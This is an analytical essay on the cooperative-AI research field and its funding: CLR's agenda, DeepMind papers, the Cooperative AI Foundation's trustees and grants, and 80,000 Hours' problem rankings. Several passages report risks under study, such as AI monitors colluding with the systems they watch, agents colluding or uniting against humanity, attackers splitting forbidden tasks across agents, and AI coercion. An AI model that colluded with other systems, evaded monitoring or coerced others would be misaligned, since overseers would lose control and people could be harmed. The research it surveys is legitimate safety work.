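The comparison works for those who can eventually join in, such as a country that loses one customer and can look for another. But pigs have nothing to bargain with, and sentient beings controlled by future AI systems might have nothing either. These cases matter most to someone with a suffering-focused view, and Dafoe's reply does not cover them.

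Training AI systems to cooperate could also make them less safe by making it easier for them to collude. Developers may use some AI systems to watch others, which works only if the overseers don't collude with the systems they are watching. Dafoe calls this risk probably one of the biggest downsides of the programme from an AGI safety perspective, and thinks it should be at the top of the research agenda.

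The 2020 paper devotes more space to coercion, which it defines as getting something from someone through threats or force. Knowing what another agent fears can help a system make a fair offer, but it can also help it choose a threat. A system that can make its promises believable can also make its threats believable. Clifton had given much the same warning about his own research agenda earlier that year.

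*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* argues that if everyone gets better at coercion, the gains should largely cancel out, as they do when two chess players both take lessons, whereas gains in cooperation add up. The paper extends this argument to destructive abilities, saying that nuclear weapons have not led to more destruction, because leaders who had them became much more careful with each other.

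This is the weakest step in the argument. A few decades without nuclear war is weak evidence about a catastrophe that might be unlikely in any given year. The step also fits badly with what Dafoe said in 2025 about the expected harm from nuclear brinkmanship. CLR's researchers, who worry mainly about rare and extreme outcomes, would find little reassurance in it.

The DeepMind researchers' practical suggestions are more promising. They ask whether research could focus on abilities that help cooperation more than coercion. A contract needs the consent of everyone it binds, so it may be harder to use for a threat than a commitment that one agent can make alone. They also propose testing how inclined AI agents are to coerce others.

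### War, threats and suffering in the 2020 paper

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* mentions war in about half a dozen passages, and in all of them the fighting is between people. It describes avoiding nuclear war as a global cooperation problem, and civil and interstate wars as something political scientists study. It also uses the hotline and nuclear deterrence as examples. The section on commitment adds that civil war can follow when rulers can't make believable promises, and that sudden shifts of power can endanger peace between great powers.

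The researchers discuss threats mainly when they cover commitment and coercion. They come closest to CLR's central worry near the end of the paper, where they ask how AI systems should behave with respect to deception and threats. They do not discuss a war between AI systems, and suffering is not one of their subjects.

They also don't cite Clifton's agenda, which had been out for eleven months and covered much of the same theory. They do cite one agenda from the AI safety community, Andrew Critch and David Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. They thank 25 people for their input, including Critch, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, who developed the theory of moral trade. Clifton, Baumann and Oesterheld are not on the list.

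The omission doesn't prove that CLR had no influence, since scholars often leave out relevant work. But the paper contains no sign that the researchers got their concern from CLR. If they reached it independently, it is better evidence of what people with other values care about than if they had borrowed it. Their concern, though, was with the importance of cooperation in general.

### A contest for cooperative agents

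By 2024, researchers from the two groups were working together. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest held at NeurIPS 2024. Seven of its 18 main authors were at Google DeepMind. Clifton, also a main author, listed affiliations with CLR and the Cooperative AI Foundation, which grew out of Dafoe's 2020 paper.

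Concordia is a text-based simulated world in which agents built on large language models propose actions and a "game master" decides what happens as a result. The contest used five settings: friends choosing a pub, haggling, the formation of a state, collective action by workers, and a reality show. Entrants wrote the code around the language model, such as its memory, but did not supply the model itself, so that teams with more money couldn't win by paying for a better one.

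The organisers tested each agent in two kinds of scenario. In "resident" scenarios, most participants were copies of the entrant's agent and a minority followed some other strategy, which showed whether the copies would keep cooperating. In "visitor" scenarios, the entrant's agent was in the minority and had to fit in with strangers, some of whom were naive altruists, some stubborn, and some willing to cooperate only if others did. The score depended on the share of participants who cooperated.

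The organisers used scenarios the entrants had never seen for the final evaluation. They ranked the agents with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, and had the top five play one another to decide the winner. Some agents negotiated with moderate success but struggled badly when they had to persuade others or enforce norms. These agents ran on 2024 language models, and current models are much more capable, so the result is a poor guide to what AI can do now.

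The contest is relevant to AI conflict because it tests how agents behave with partners they have never met. Smith and colleagues wanted to know this, as did Stastny and colleagues. A failed haggle is a small example of costly conflict as CLR defines it, since both sides would have preferred a deal.

But the score does not measure how much damage a breakdown causes, and a lost sale does far less damage than a war. The organisers also chose scenarios in which an agent does well if and only if it takes opportunities for mutual gain, so an agent that got its way by threatening the others should do badly. That is sensible in a contest meant to reward cooperation, but a high score therefore does not show how an agent would behave where threats work.

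### Many agents that work too well together

More recent work at DeepMind has moved further from conflict. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, point out that most alignment methods assume a single powerful system. They think AGI might first appear as a "patchwork" of less capable agents that pass tasks to one another and can do together what none could do alone.

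Their example is a group of AI agents producing a financial report. One agent coordinates the work, a second searches for company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth writes code to analyse them. This arrangement saves money because a cheap specialist is good enough for most tasks and the best general model is expensive. A developer could test all four agents separately and never discover what the group can do. A patchwork AGI might therefore emerge without anyone noticing at first, and when something went wrong it could be hard to tell which agent was responsible.

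Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence: the design of the markets in which agents trade, the safety of each agent, monitoring, and regulation. The first layer includes keeping these markets separate from the open internet and the real financial system, and having people check what the agents produce before it affects the outside world.

They cite the 2020 paper as a forerunner, but conflict is not central to their case. They introduce the defences with two other harms, collusion and failures of coordination. A war between agents could count as an extreme failure of coordination, which would make it one hazard among many. Their main scenario involves almost the opposite danger, that the agents in a patchwork work together so well that they become something nobody planned.

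Other researchers have since taken up the idea as a question of governance. In 2026, Pierucci and colleagues published *Institutional AI*, a framework for distributional AGI safety. *Agentic AI, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and the Institutional Turn* (2026), which is about law and finance, cites both their paper and the original.

### Is this CLR's concern?

The 2020 paper and CLR's agenda share many methods and a theory of why bargaining fails, but they have different goals. Dafoe and his co-authors would count it as a success if a project made AI purchasing agents reach agreement 10% more often, which would hardly matter to CLR. CLR would consider it a great achievement to ensure that AI systems never carry out threats against sentient beings, even if the number of deals stayed the same. That achievement might not change any score in the Concordia contest.

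Dafoe's own reasons are much closer to CLR's. He thinks AI systems could serve rival states faithfully and still bring disaster, which is CLR's main argument for treating conflict as a separate problem from alignment. He reached this view by studying great powers, and his case doesn't depend on giving special weight to suffering. He is therefore a good example of someone who shares part of CLR's concern but has different values.

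He regards global coordination as nearly essential to a good future, so he comes closer to endorsing conflict prevention as a priority than most people who merely agree that conflict would be bad. But the coordination failures he has in mind include climate change, trade and pandemics as well as war. He did not tell 80,000 Hours how he would divide additional funding between preventing AI conflict and the other work cooperative AI might do.

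## Who pays for the Cooperative AI Foundation, who runs it and what does it fund?

Dafoe has helped divide money between these kinds of work. Until May 2025 he chaired the Cooperative AI Foundation, a small charity that pays for research on cooperative AI. He and his co-authors announced it in their *Nature* commentary of May 2021, and it became an English company that June, according to the Charity Commission's *Governing document COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*. Nearly all its money comes from one donor with close ties to CLR, but most of its trustees have made their careers elsewhere. The trustees' funding choices are therefore better evidence about people with other values than the existence of the money is.

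### One funder, three names

The donor, a Swiss nonprofit then called the Center for Emerging Risk Research, committed $15 million. In a statement on the Cooperative AI Foundation's first website, the nonprofit described its purpose as research on how to "improve the quality of life of future generations". The EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures* (2023) says the nonprofit was founded in 2019 and changed its name to Polaris Ventures in July 2022. It has since become Macroscopic Ventures.

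Contributors to the EA Forum put the funder's equity at about $45 million in late 2020, $350 million in late May 2021 and $550 million that September, mostly in assets that it could not easily sell. By July 2022 its assets were down to around $200 million. The $15 million commitment was a third of what the funder had a few months before the announcement but about 4% of what it had a few weeks afterwards, so the amount is a poor guide to how highly the funder ranked cooperative AI against other causes.

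Some of the wealth is, or was, invested in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The investment-tracking website StartupIntros lists the funder's first investment in Anthropic in May 2021, the month the *Nature* commentary appeared, and a second in April 2022. So the funder has had a financial interest in a leading AI company while paying researchers to study the dangers of AI.

Macroscopic Ventures gave around $30 million in grants in 2025, according to the EA Forum entry *Macroscopic Ventures* (2026). The entry lists its aims as reducing existential risks from conflict, preventing catastrophic misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical people, and improving the welfare of AI systems. Macroscopic's own profile on the jobs site Idealist also lists animal welfare as an aim. The profile gives a staff of 14 and a budget of up to $100 million a year, which includes investments as well as grants.

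### Is Macroscopic suffering-focused?

Macroscopic is linked to suffering-focused organisations through Jonas Vollmer, who co-founded and co-led it. He had earlier co-founded the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in 2013 and helped to lead it, according to CLR's *Team* page. In its plans for 2020, the Effective Altruism Foundation, then CLR's parent organisation, described its mission as building a global community of people who work on "reducing risks of astronomical suffering".

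The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) lists Macroscopic among its institutional donors on its *Transparency* (2026) page. Clifton is now a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic and a trustee of CLR.

These ties involve people and money, but they don't make Macroscopic a branch of either organisation. In 2021 it was already a separate nonprofit with its own name and assets.

The claim that Macroscopic itself gives special weight to suffering is an inference. On Idealist, it says it wants "a future guided by reason and compassion", which almost anyone could accept. The 2021 statement about future generations is just as broad. The EA Forum entry describes conflict as an existential risk, and none of the three mentions s-risks.

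The choice of causes fits the inference. People who want to prevent extreme suffering worry about conflict between AI systems, malevolent people with powerful AI, and the mistreatment of digital minds and animals. But each of these causes also has supporters with other values. Macroscopic's silence about suffering is not much evidence either way. Its staff could be avoiding the word for the same reasons that CLR's staff chose a neutral name, or their views could have broadened as the organisation grew.

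Concern about extreme suffering was probably an important reason for the 2021 commitment. A co-founder of CLR had recently helped to set up the funder, and CLR had just published an agenda on conflict between AI systems. The case is weaker for Macroscopic in 2026, which has a larger staff and more causes. If the inference were wrong, the Foundation would be much better evidence that people with other values endorse the work, because its main supporter would be one of them.

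### How much of the income comes from Macroscopic?

Macroscopic provided the Cooperative AI Foundation with $3.0 million in 2024, as part of a four-year commitment of $11.4 million, according to the Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024). At $1.28 to the pound, roughly the average rate for 2024, that is £2.34 million, or about 99% of the Foundation's total income of £2,368,177. This share is an estimate because the accounts don't break down income by donor.

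The four-year commitment averages $2.85 million a year, a little under a tenth of what Macroscopic gave away in 2025. It may be the rest of the original promise, since the Cooperative AI Foundation still says it is backed by $15 million from Macroscopic. The foundation's income was similar in earlier years. The Charity Commission's *Financial history COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION* lists £2.42 million for 2022 and £1.97 million for 2023, almost all from donations.

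Other organisations have helped in smaller ways. The Foresight Institute, which makes grants for work on AI safety, lists the Cooperative AI Foundation among its past projects. The Evens Foundation and the Cooperative AI Foundation both supported a nine-month project in which a group called FARI built a simulated population of citizens. In June 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation launched a $10 million call for research with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the British agency ARIA. In the last two cases, the partners funded research alongside the Foundation rather than funding the Foundation itself.

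By 2024 the Foundation had little need of another donor, so a lack of other donors doesn't show that nobody else thought it worth supporting. It ended the year with £2.72 million in reserves, about 18 times the minimum its trustees had set. It received just over 350 grant applications that year and funded three of them, for £657,000, with revisions pending on two more. A shortage of money can't explain why it turned down so many. A donor who admired the Foundation could reasonably have given her money to something else, as she might on learning that another donor would fill a charity's funding gap.

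If Macroscopic had withdrawn, the reserves would also have kept the Foundation going for about 19 months at its 2024 rate of spending. Seeing whether anyone else then funded it would reveal the most about endorsement, but that situation has not arisen so far.

### The trustees

In 2021 the foundation's website listed five prospective trustees. Three of them, Dafoe, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz, had just written the *Nature* commentary together. The other two were Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Ruairi Donnelly.

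This board stayed in place until 2025, when much of it changed within eight months. Amodei resigned on 1 March. In May, Hadfield replaced Dafoe as chair, though Dafoe remained a trustee, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, joined. Clifton joined on 6 June, the day Donnelly left, which suggests that he took Donnelly's seat. Thore Graepel of Google DeepMind joined in October. The Foundation's website still lists Horvitz as a sixth trustee, but OpenCharities' *Cooperative Ai Foundation* page, which reproduces the official register, lists only the other five.

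Clifton is the only one of these trustees who works for the funder. Two of the others, Dafoe and Graepel, work at Google DeepMind. Graepel co-wrote the 2020 paper and the *Nature* commentary, and according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees*, he now leads a team working on "post-AGI futures". The board has therefore kept its links to the researchers who started the field and gained someone who ran CLR.

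The trustees set the Foundation's strategy and, under the rules in the 2024 accounts, take the final decision on any grant above £50,000. A committee that includes outside advisers makes recommendations to them. All the Foundation's funds are unrestricted, so the trustees may spend them on anything within its charitable purposes. Macroscopic can refuse to renew its support, and Clifton has a vote, but the accounts show no money that Macroscopic has reserved for work on conflict.

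A trustee can join the board without considering AI conflict a priority. The Foundation's legal purposes are to advance research on AI, with a focus on "cooperative intelligence", and to protect the public by promoting safe uses of AI. They mention neither conflict nor threats. Someone could serve because she wants AI to help people work together, without ever having compared AI conflict with other dangers. Trustees are unpaid and give up some of their time, but they keep their main jobs.

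The outsiders also appear to have different reasons for being there, though all are good reasons to join a charity for cooperative AI. Only Dafoe's are close to CLR's, since he fears that rival states could bring about disaster even with well-aligned AI. Hadfield stressed the need for AI that can achieve "cooperation with and for humans" when she welcomed the Foundation's first chief executive (Fernández Ashman 2026, *CAIF Appoints First CEO*). Tang's experience is in government, and in 2025 the Foundation was looking for a role in work on AI and democratic participation.

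Amodei's name on the 2021 list is weaker evidence of independent interest than it would be if he had no other connection to the funder. The funder invested in Anthropic, the AI company he heads, at about the time he agreed to serve. He may have joined mainly because he cared about the subject, and nothing in the record suggests that the investment depended on his joining.

An average of six people worked for the Foundation in 2024. Lewis Hammond, the research director, was a summer research fellow at CLR in 2021, so he knew the group's concerns well, though the fellowship doesn't show that he is suffering-focused himself. The new chief executive, Brigit Goebelbecker, came from the UK government's AI Security Institute in October 2026.

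### What the Foundation wants to fund

The Foundation chooses projects by how important and neglected the research is and how likely it is to make progress. It wants improvements over the next 10 to 20 years or longer that would be unlikely without its support.

The Cooperative AI Foundation has also adopted a principle of "differential progress", meaning that it favours research that advances cooperation more than it advances deception, manipulation or coercion. This reflects a worry, which Clifton and the 2020 paper both raise, that better ways of making commitments could also make threats more effective.

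In March 2022 Clifton and Sammy Martin, both affiliated with CLR, gave a seminar for the Foundation on why to pursue differential progress and how to measure it. The principle has broad appeal because nobody with ordinary values wants AI to be better at extortion. It affects which cooperation research the Foundation should support, but doesn't require it to support research on conflict.

### Seventeen grants

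By July 2025 the Foundation had published details of 17 research grants. The Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) listed the first 12, and the Cooperative AI Foundation (2025) added five, with four more to come. The 17 grants are worth about $3.7 million, converted at $1.28 to the pound, $1.10 to the euro and 10 Swedish kronor to the dollar.

The table sorts projects by what each would produce if it succeeded, based on the Foundation's summaries. A project counts as work on conflict if its main product would help explain, measure or prevent fights, threats, spite or catastrophic failures of cooperation involving AI systems. Projects that would make AI agents cooperate better, or measure how well they cooperate, count as work on general cooperative skill. The third group contains projects that would mainly benefit people who want different things and need to make a joint decision.

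| Main aim | Projects, by institution | Grants | Approximate value | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict or bargaining failure between AI systems | Carnegie Mellon, CLR, Uppsala, SIPRI | 4 | $696,000 | 19% |
| General cooperative skill and benchmarks | Oxford, MIT, University College London, Cornell, Bonn, Harvard (leaders and followers), Washington with Berkeley, Michigan, Washington (norms), New York University | 10 | $2,055,000 | 56% |
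| AI that helps people cooperate | Harvard (combining preferences), Harvard (humanitarian negotiation) | 2 | $447,000 | 12% |
| Other | Stanford | 1 | $500,000 | 14% |

The share for conflict depends heavily on how one grant is classified. The largest grant in that row, $500,000, went to the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon University, which develops game theory to help advanced machine agents cooperate. The grant counts as work on conflict because the Foundation's summary says the lab's research should build an understanding of how to avoid "catastrophic cooperation failure between AI systems". The lab's work on cooperation could also be classified as general research, which would reduce the share for conflict from 19% to 5%.

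Another hard case is a grant of $450,000 to researchers at Washington and Berkeley who study how language models negotiate. The Foundation hopes the work could help people defend themselves against models that deceive or coerce. But the researchers' main product is a set of tests for how well models negotiate, model other agents and reason about morality in conversations with people, so the grant counts as general skill. If it moved to the first row, conflict's share would rise to 31% if Carnegie Mellon stayed there, or be 17% if Carnegie Mellon moved out.

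By any of these counts, most of the money went to projects that weren't about conflict. One of these general projects was Akbir Khan's work at University College London on "opponent shaping", where an agent considers how its actions will change what other agents learn. For example, it might refuse an unfair offer so that its partner learns to make better ones. In another, Wolfram Barfuss in Bonn studies when large groups of learning agents start to cooperate without being designed to, using games that resemble the problem of cutting carbon emissions.

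One Harvard project studies how a leader can get others to cooperate when the leader commits to a strategy first and they respond. Researchers on the Michigan project want to measure agents by the results they bring about, so that an agent would get credit for finding a clever deal as well as for caring about others. At MIT, Dylan Hadfield-Menell ran a contest that tested agents on bargaining, commitment and other skills, and attracted 672 entries from 117 teams.

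These projects could all help to prevent AI conflict. An agent that bargains better should fail to reach a deal less often. But a researcher who cared only about traffic, trade or climate policy could have proposed nearly any of them. The researchers at Stanford are studying how people judge whether one agent helped or hindered another, which is even less directly related to preventing AI conflict.

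The three remaining conflict grants total $196,000, less than the average general grant of $205,000. CLR received £74,344 to study how models acquire goals that concern other agents, such as spite. Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, is developing ways to measure how good AI systems are at coercion. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) studied how interacting AI agents could endanger international security, partly to raise awareness among diplomats.

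The grant to CLR isn't evidence of uptake outside suffering-focused organisations, because the money came from one of CLR's own donors. The two Swedish grants, to Hatz and SIPRI, are better evidence. Both recipients work in a tradition of research on war and disarmament, where researchers have their own reasons to worry about threats. The sums were modest, so the grants don't show how the recipients would rank this work against their other projects, but they do show that people who study conflict between states can see a connection between their subject and AI agents.

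These three grants are among the five on the 2025 list. By then, the Foundation had given applicants more specific descriptions of what it wanted, according to its *Research Grants 2025* page. This may mark a move towards funding work on conflict, but five grants are too few to establish a trend, and the amounts are small.

Besides research grants, the Foundation funds doctoral fellowships and other early-career programmes, which received about a third of the £1.03 million in grants it paid out in 2024. Some of the newest fellows will study how agents coordinate secretly or collude, according to the Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*. Those are problems of too much cooperation between AI systems, and solving them might not make war between AI systems any less likely.

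The list reflects the proposals the Foundation received as well as the trustees' preferences. If few good researchers apply to work on threats, even a board that cares about threats will fund little work on them. But the Foundation had money to spare in 2024, and a board that considered AI conflict the most important part of its subject could have set up a separate programme for it.

### The Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab

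The Cooperative AI Foundation's first major grant went to the lab at Carnegie Mellon, but most of the lab's money came from elsewhere. The Foundation's *Announcements* said that the Foundation would provide $500,000 and its funder, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, another $3 million. The Center directly gave this one lab about four-fifths as much as the Foundation awarded in all 17 of its published grants.

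Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist known for his work on game theory, leads the lab. Ordinary game theory was developed around people and companies, which can't copy themselves or show each other exactly how they will decide. AI agents might be able to do both, like the programs in Tennenholtz's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Conitzer gave a talk called "AI Agents May Cooperate Better if They Don't Resemble Us" in the Foundation's seminar series.

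The lab's assistant director is Caspar Oesterheld, who developed safe Pareto improvements. He was a researcher at CLR from 2016 to 2018 and still advises it. This is the clearest case of the suffering-focused programme reaching an established university department, through the funder's money and a former CLR researcher.

If the lab counts as work on conflict, adding Macroscopic's $3 million for it to the 17 grants would raise the share for conflict from 19% to 55%. Macroscopic's direct giving therefore seems much closer to CLR's interests than the Foundation's choices are. This may be because the trustees' wider interests lead the Foundation towards general research, or because Macroscopic had already paid for the most promising conflict work itself and left the Foundation to support the rest.

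### Multi-agent risks

In February 2025 the Foundation published its most ambitious research, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Lewis Hammond, Alan Chan, Jesse Clifton and about 40 others. The trustees wanted a broad reference work that would persuade people with other concerns about AI that interactions between many systems matter, and explain why testing one system at a time isn't enough.

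Hammond and his colleagues describe three ways in which groups of AI agents can fail. In miscoordination, the agents have the same goal but don't manage to act together. For example, two self-driving cars that are both trying to let an ambulance through might block it because they learned different rules of the road. In conflict, the agents have different goals and fail to reach an outcome that would have been better for all of them. In collusion, the agents cooperate when people need them to compete or check each other. Two pricing programs that learn to keep prices high are colluding, even if nobody told them to.

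Conflict is thus one of three failures. Here it includes military escalation and extortion, which are CLR's central concerns, as well as cases in which each agent takes a little too much of a shared resource until nothing is left.

The researchers then list seven factors that make such failures more likely. Two of them, information asymmetries and commitment problems, match causes of conflict on Clifton's earlier list. Another is selection pressures, which are features of training or the market that favour some kinds of agent over others and could favour aggressive or spiteful ones.

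The other four factors have more to do with accidents and attacks. Network effects let an error or a harmful instruction spread from one agent to the next. Destabilising dynamics are feedback loops like the one behind the 2010 flash crash. Emergent agency means a group of agents can develop abilities or goals that none of its members has, which is also the danger in DeepMind's idea of a patchwork AGI. Multi-agent security covers new openings for attackers, who might divide a forbidden task among several agents so that each part looks harmless.

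A government official could adopt much of this without accepting CLR's view of where the greatest risks are. The Foundation gave a shortened draft to the people preparing the European Union's code of practice for AI companies and took part in two of the working groups. The trustees reported that later drafts of the code included most of the Foundation's additions on multi-agent risks. Those additions concerned multi-agent safety as a whole, so an official who worried only about collusion or cascading errors would have had enough reason to accept them.

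The authors include Edward Hughes and Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind, Hadfield at Johns Hopkins, Kate Larson at Waterloo, and academics from many other universities. The group is less independent of the Foundation than this range of employers suggests. Hammond works for the Foundation, Hadfield is a trustee, and at least seven others had received its research grants, including Conitzer, Barfuss and Khan.

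The first three authors are also all connected to CLR. Clifton led it for years, and Hammond and Chan were summer fellows there, in 2021 and 2022. Oesterheld is an author too. The DeepMind researchers' 2020 paper had no authors from CLR and did not discuss war between AI systems. Five years later, with several authors linked to CLR, conflict had become one of the field's three main categories of failure. CLR's influence can't be the whole explanation, because other things had also changed, most importantly that people had started using AI agents. But the change is weaker evidence of endorsement than it would be if researchers with no link to CLR had made it.

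## What does 80,000 Hours advise people to work on?

80,000 Hours gives free career advice to people who want to do as much good as possible through their work, and it publishes a ranking of the world's problems. It doesn't depend on a suffering-focused donor. According to Longterm Wiki's *80,000 Hours*, 80% of its funding comes from Coefficient Giving, which isn't suffering-focused. The ranking therefore comes close to showing whether people with other values endorse AI conflict prevention.

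According to the same wiki, 80,000 Hours has reached more than 10 million readers, and more than 3,000 people have reported significant changes to their career plans. Some would have made those changes anyway. But 80,000 Hours thinks fewer than 50 people in the world work explicitly on reducing s-risks, so a strong recommendation could easily double that number.

80,000 Hours has ranked AI among its top problems since 2016. In April 2025 it narrowed its focus to helping people make the transition to AGI go well. Its staff stopped actively investigating problems unrelated to advanced AI and began writing about a wider range of dangers from AI.

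### How the rankings work

The staff try to estimate where one more person could do the most good by comparing the scale of each problem, how neglected it is and how much progress seems possible. They are willing to work on problems where success is unlikely if the stakes are high enough. They say the answers depend on their values, which include concern for future generations, animals and perhaps digital minds. Neither the criteria nor these values give special weight to suffering.

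80,000 Hours seeks outside advice, but partly from people who already agree with it. An EA Forum post, *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, quotes its statement that it regularly surveys experts and advisers "who share our values". The ranking is therefore good evidence of what one influential group of longtermists thinks, but weaker evidence of what longtermists in general think.

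The seven core problems on the website's current menu are loss of control over AI, extreme power concentration, engineered pandemics, great power conflict, factory farming, global health and climate change. The six "emerging priorities" are the moral status of digital minds, gradual disempowerment, s-risks, AI-enhanced decision making, space governance and catastrophic AI misuse. Conflict between AI systems is in neither group.

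The emerging priorities took roughly their present form in June 2025. In *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025), 80,000 Hours described them as more speculative issues that could become critical as AI develops, and said some could be the best option for people who are particularly well placed to make progress.

In the same revision, 80,000 Hours ranked AI-enabled power grabs near the top of the list, although the field was new and only a handful of people were working in it. The small number of people working on AI conflict therefore can't explain why that problem is missing.

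### The s-risk profile

80,000 Hours explains its view of each problem in an article called a profile. Its profile on s-risks, *‘S-risks’* (Hilton, 2022), appeared in September 2022. At the time, according to the EA Forum's *S-risk* entry, 80,000 Hours rated s-risks a "potential highest priority area", meaning that closer examination might show them to be a top problem. The new label, "emerging priority", is about as tentative as the old one.

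80,000 Hours rates its profile on s-risks "sometimes recommended". It says that work on s-risks "could be among the best ways of improving the long-term future", but that it knows of fewer high-impact opportunities there than in its top problems. By comparison, it rates its profile on loss of control "Recommended - highest priority".

The estimate of fewer than 50 people was already in the 2022 version, so it may be out of date. Such a small number is not unusual among the problems 80,000 Hours covers. *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* says that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and that tens of people work on each of many other risks.

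The term "s-risk" can mean a future with far more suffering than Earth has seen so far, which 80,000 Hours considers a real possibility, especially if the future contains many more individuals. But people often use the term for outcomes so bad that human extinction would be better. 80,000 Hours guesses that these are very unlikely, with a chance "much lower than risks of human extinction", and says this is part of why it focuses more on extinction.

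Its reasons for optimism are that there may be strong incentives to prevent s-risks and that most agents seek happiness and avoid suffering. Its reasons for concern are factory farming, slavery, and the wider range of things, including terrible ones, that advanced technology would let people do. It also says that the probability of s-risks is hard to know because so few people have studied them.

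This apparent disagreement with CLR about probabilities also depends on values. Suppose, for illustration, that extinction has a 10% chance and a future worse than extinction has a 0.1% chance. Someone who values a good future at 100, extinction at 0 and the terrible future at −100 would lose 100 through extinction and 200 through the terrible future. Multiplied by their chances, these losses are 10 and 0.2, so extinction matters 50 times as much to her. A suffering-focused person might value the good future at only 1 and agree about everything else. Her expected losses would both be about 0.1, so the two dangers would matter about equally to her.

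80,000 Hours could therefore be right about the odds without giving CLR's researchers a reason to change their priorities. Even if CLR persuaded 80,000 Hours that s-risks are several times more likely than it thought, 80,000 Hours might still put extinction first.

In the profile's advice on how to help, 80,000 Hours says that only some of the AI work it recommends seems directly relevant to s-risks, and that the relevant work often concerns how AI systems interact with each other or with people. One example it gives is cooperative AI, which it describes as making sure that systems that seem safe individually don't produce bad outcomes together. It also mentions other work on multi-agent systems.

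Conflict also appears among the possible causes of agential s-risks that 80,000 Hours lists, as "negative-sum strategic interactions", in which the parties together lose more than they gain. 80,000 Hours also suggests promoting international cooperation to reduce the incentives for war, hostage-taking and torture. CLR is one of the two organisations it names. But 80,000 Hours advises people to understand the area well before trying to achieve anything substantial in it, so its immediate recommendation is mostly to do research or to interest others in the subject.

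### Loss of control, war and gradual disempowerment

In July 2025, 80,000 Hours published its current profile on loss of control, *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* (Fenwick and Qureshi, 2025). It replaced a 2022 article, as Qureshi (2025) explained in *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI*. Fenwick and Qureshi warn that AI systems with long-term goals might disempower humanity to pursue those goals.

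Fenwick and Qureshi list cooperative AI under "other technical safety work that might be useful". They want researchers to design incentives and protocols that would lead even an AI system whose goals clash with people's to cooperate instead of seizing power. The conflict they hope to prevent is between AI and humanity, which is a different problem from a war between two AI systems that each faithfully serve their own government.

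One of the same profile's three routes to disempowerment is that many different AI systems unite against humanity. Cooperative AI could make this danger worse, because systems that are good at making deals with each other would find it easier to unite. Dafoe considers such collusion one of the biggest possible downsides of his research programme. Fenwick and Qureshi mention both the remedy and the danger but don't discuss how to get the remedy without the danger.

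They also imagine AI systems competing for resources after they have taken over. This is close to what worries CLR, but by then the catastrophe has already happened, because humanity has lost control of its future. Someone who cares most about suffering would think a great deal still depends on whether those systems fight and what they threaten to do.

80,000 Hours announced its profile on war between great powers in *What the war in Ukraine shows us about catastrophic risks* (2023), and in June 2025 it made nuclear weapons part of the same problem. The profile, *Great power conflict*, opens with an American reconnaissance pilot's navigation error near the North Pole during the Cuban Missile Crisis. It presents AI as something that could make war between states more likely and more destructive. The short case for the problem on 80,000 Hours' rankings page mentions billions of deaths and dangerous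 arms races. These are reasons to keep states from fighting, and many people who accept them will never have thought about bargaining between AI systems.

*Gradual disempowerment* (Fenwick, 2025), a profile from April 2025, describes a future in which people hand over more and more decisions to AI because those who do outcompete those who don't. For example, a company's board might try to overrule its AI and see the share price collapse because the AI had the better strategy. Humanity could lose its influence this way even if no AI ever deceived anyone.

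One possible result is "fierce Darwinian competition between various digital agents", which Fenwick fears could leave the future with little value. This is an upside-focused reason to worry about competition between AI systems, since he is concerned about losing a good future. But he mainly recommends more research on gradual disempowerment itself. The other measures he reports, such as requiring human oversight and taxing revenue from AI, are mostly meant to preserve human influence, and none is specifically about stopping AI systems from fighting each other or carrying out threats.

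### The advice for technical researchers

80,000 Hours most directly encourages people to consider conflict in its advice on technical AI safety work. *AI safety technical research*, parts of which date from 2023, lists cooperative AI among "some exciting approaches", with interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models) and research on controlling potentially unsafe systems. It refers readers to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* and the Cooperative AI Foundation, and says cooperative AI work "seems particularly relevant for the reduction of 's-risks.'"

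80,000 Hours recommends technical safety research as a career and says it may be the best way for someone with the right skills to have an impact. It doesn't rank the approaches, and it warns that people in the field strongly disagree about which will work. A reader could therefore follow the advice by spending a whole career on interpretability.

The review also lists places to work, including Conitzer's lab at Carnegie Mellon and CLR. Its plainest reference to AI conflict is its description of CLR: "They focus on conflict between AI systems." That description has become less accurate, since most of CLR's newest research fellows work on model personas.

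80,000 Hours' broader guide, *How to use your career to reduce risks from AI*, lists seven risks, including loss of control, gradual disempowerment and the moral status of digital minds. The list doesn't include s-risks or conflict between AI systems, so someone who started there would have to look further to learn that 80,000 Hours considers either worth working on.

### Rob Wiblin's doubts

Wiblin's February 2025 interview with Dafoe covers the subject at the greatest length, with about 39 minutes on cooperative AI. Wiblin introduced the topic by saying that people who want to speed up the most helpful AI technologies had focused on alignment for years. He said Dafoe and his co-authors thought cooperation might be similarly important, at least as a use for the next person or dollar, because hardly anyone was thinking about it.

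Wiblin told Dafoe that when he read the 2020 paper, he "wasn't initially completely convinced" that people had to go far out of their way to work on this. He expected companies to build cooperative AI anyway, and he wondered why very intelligent systems wouldn't work out how to avoid conflict, as thoughtful people try to do. He later added that today's chatbots already seem nice, which made the research feel less essential.

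All of these doubts are about whether extra work is needed, and Wiblin could have had them even if he shared all of CLR's values. He did not dispute that conflict would be terrible, and he pointed out that two militaries run by AI could threaten each other and escalate in minutes, when people would have taken days or months.

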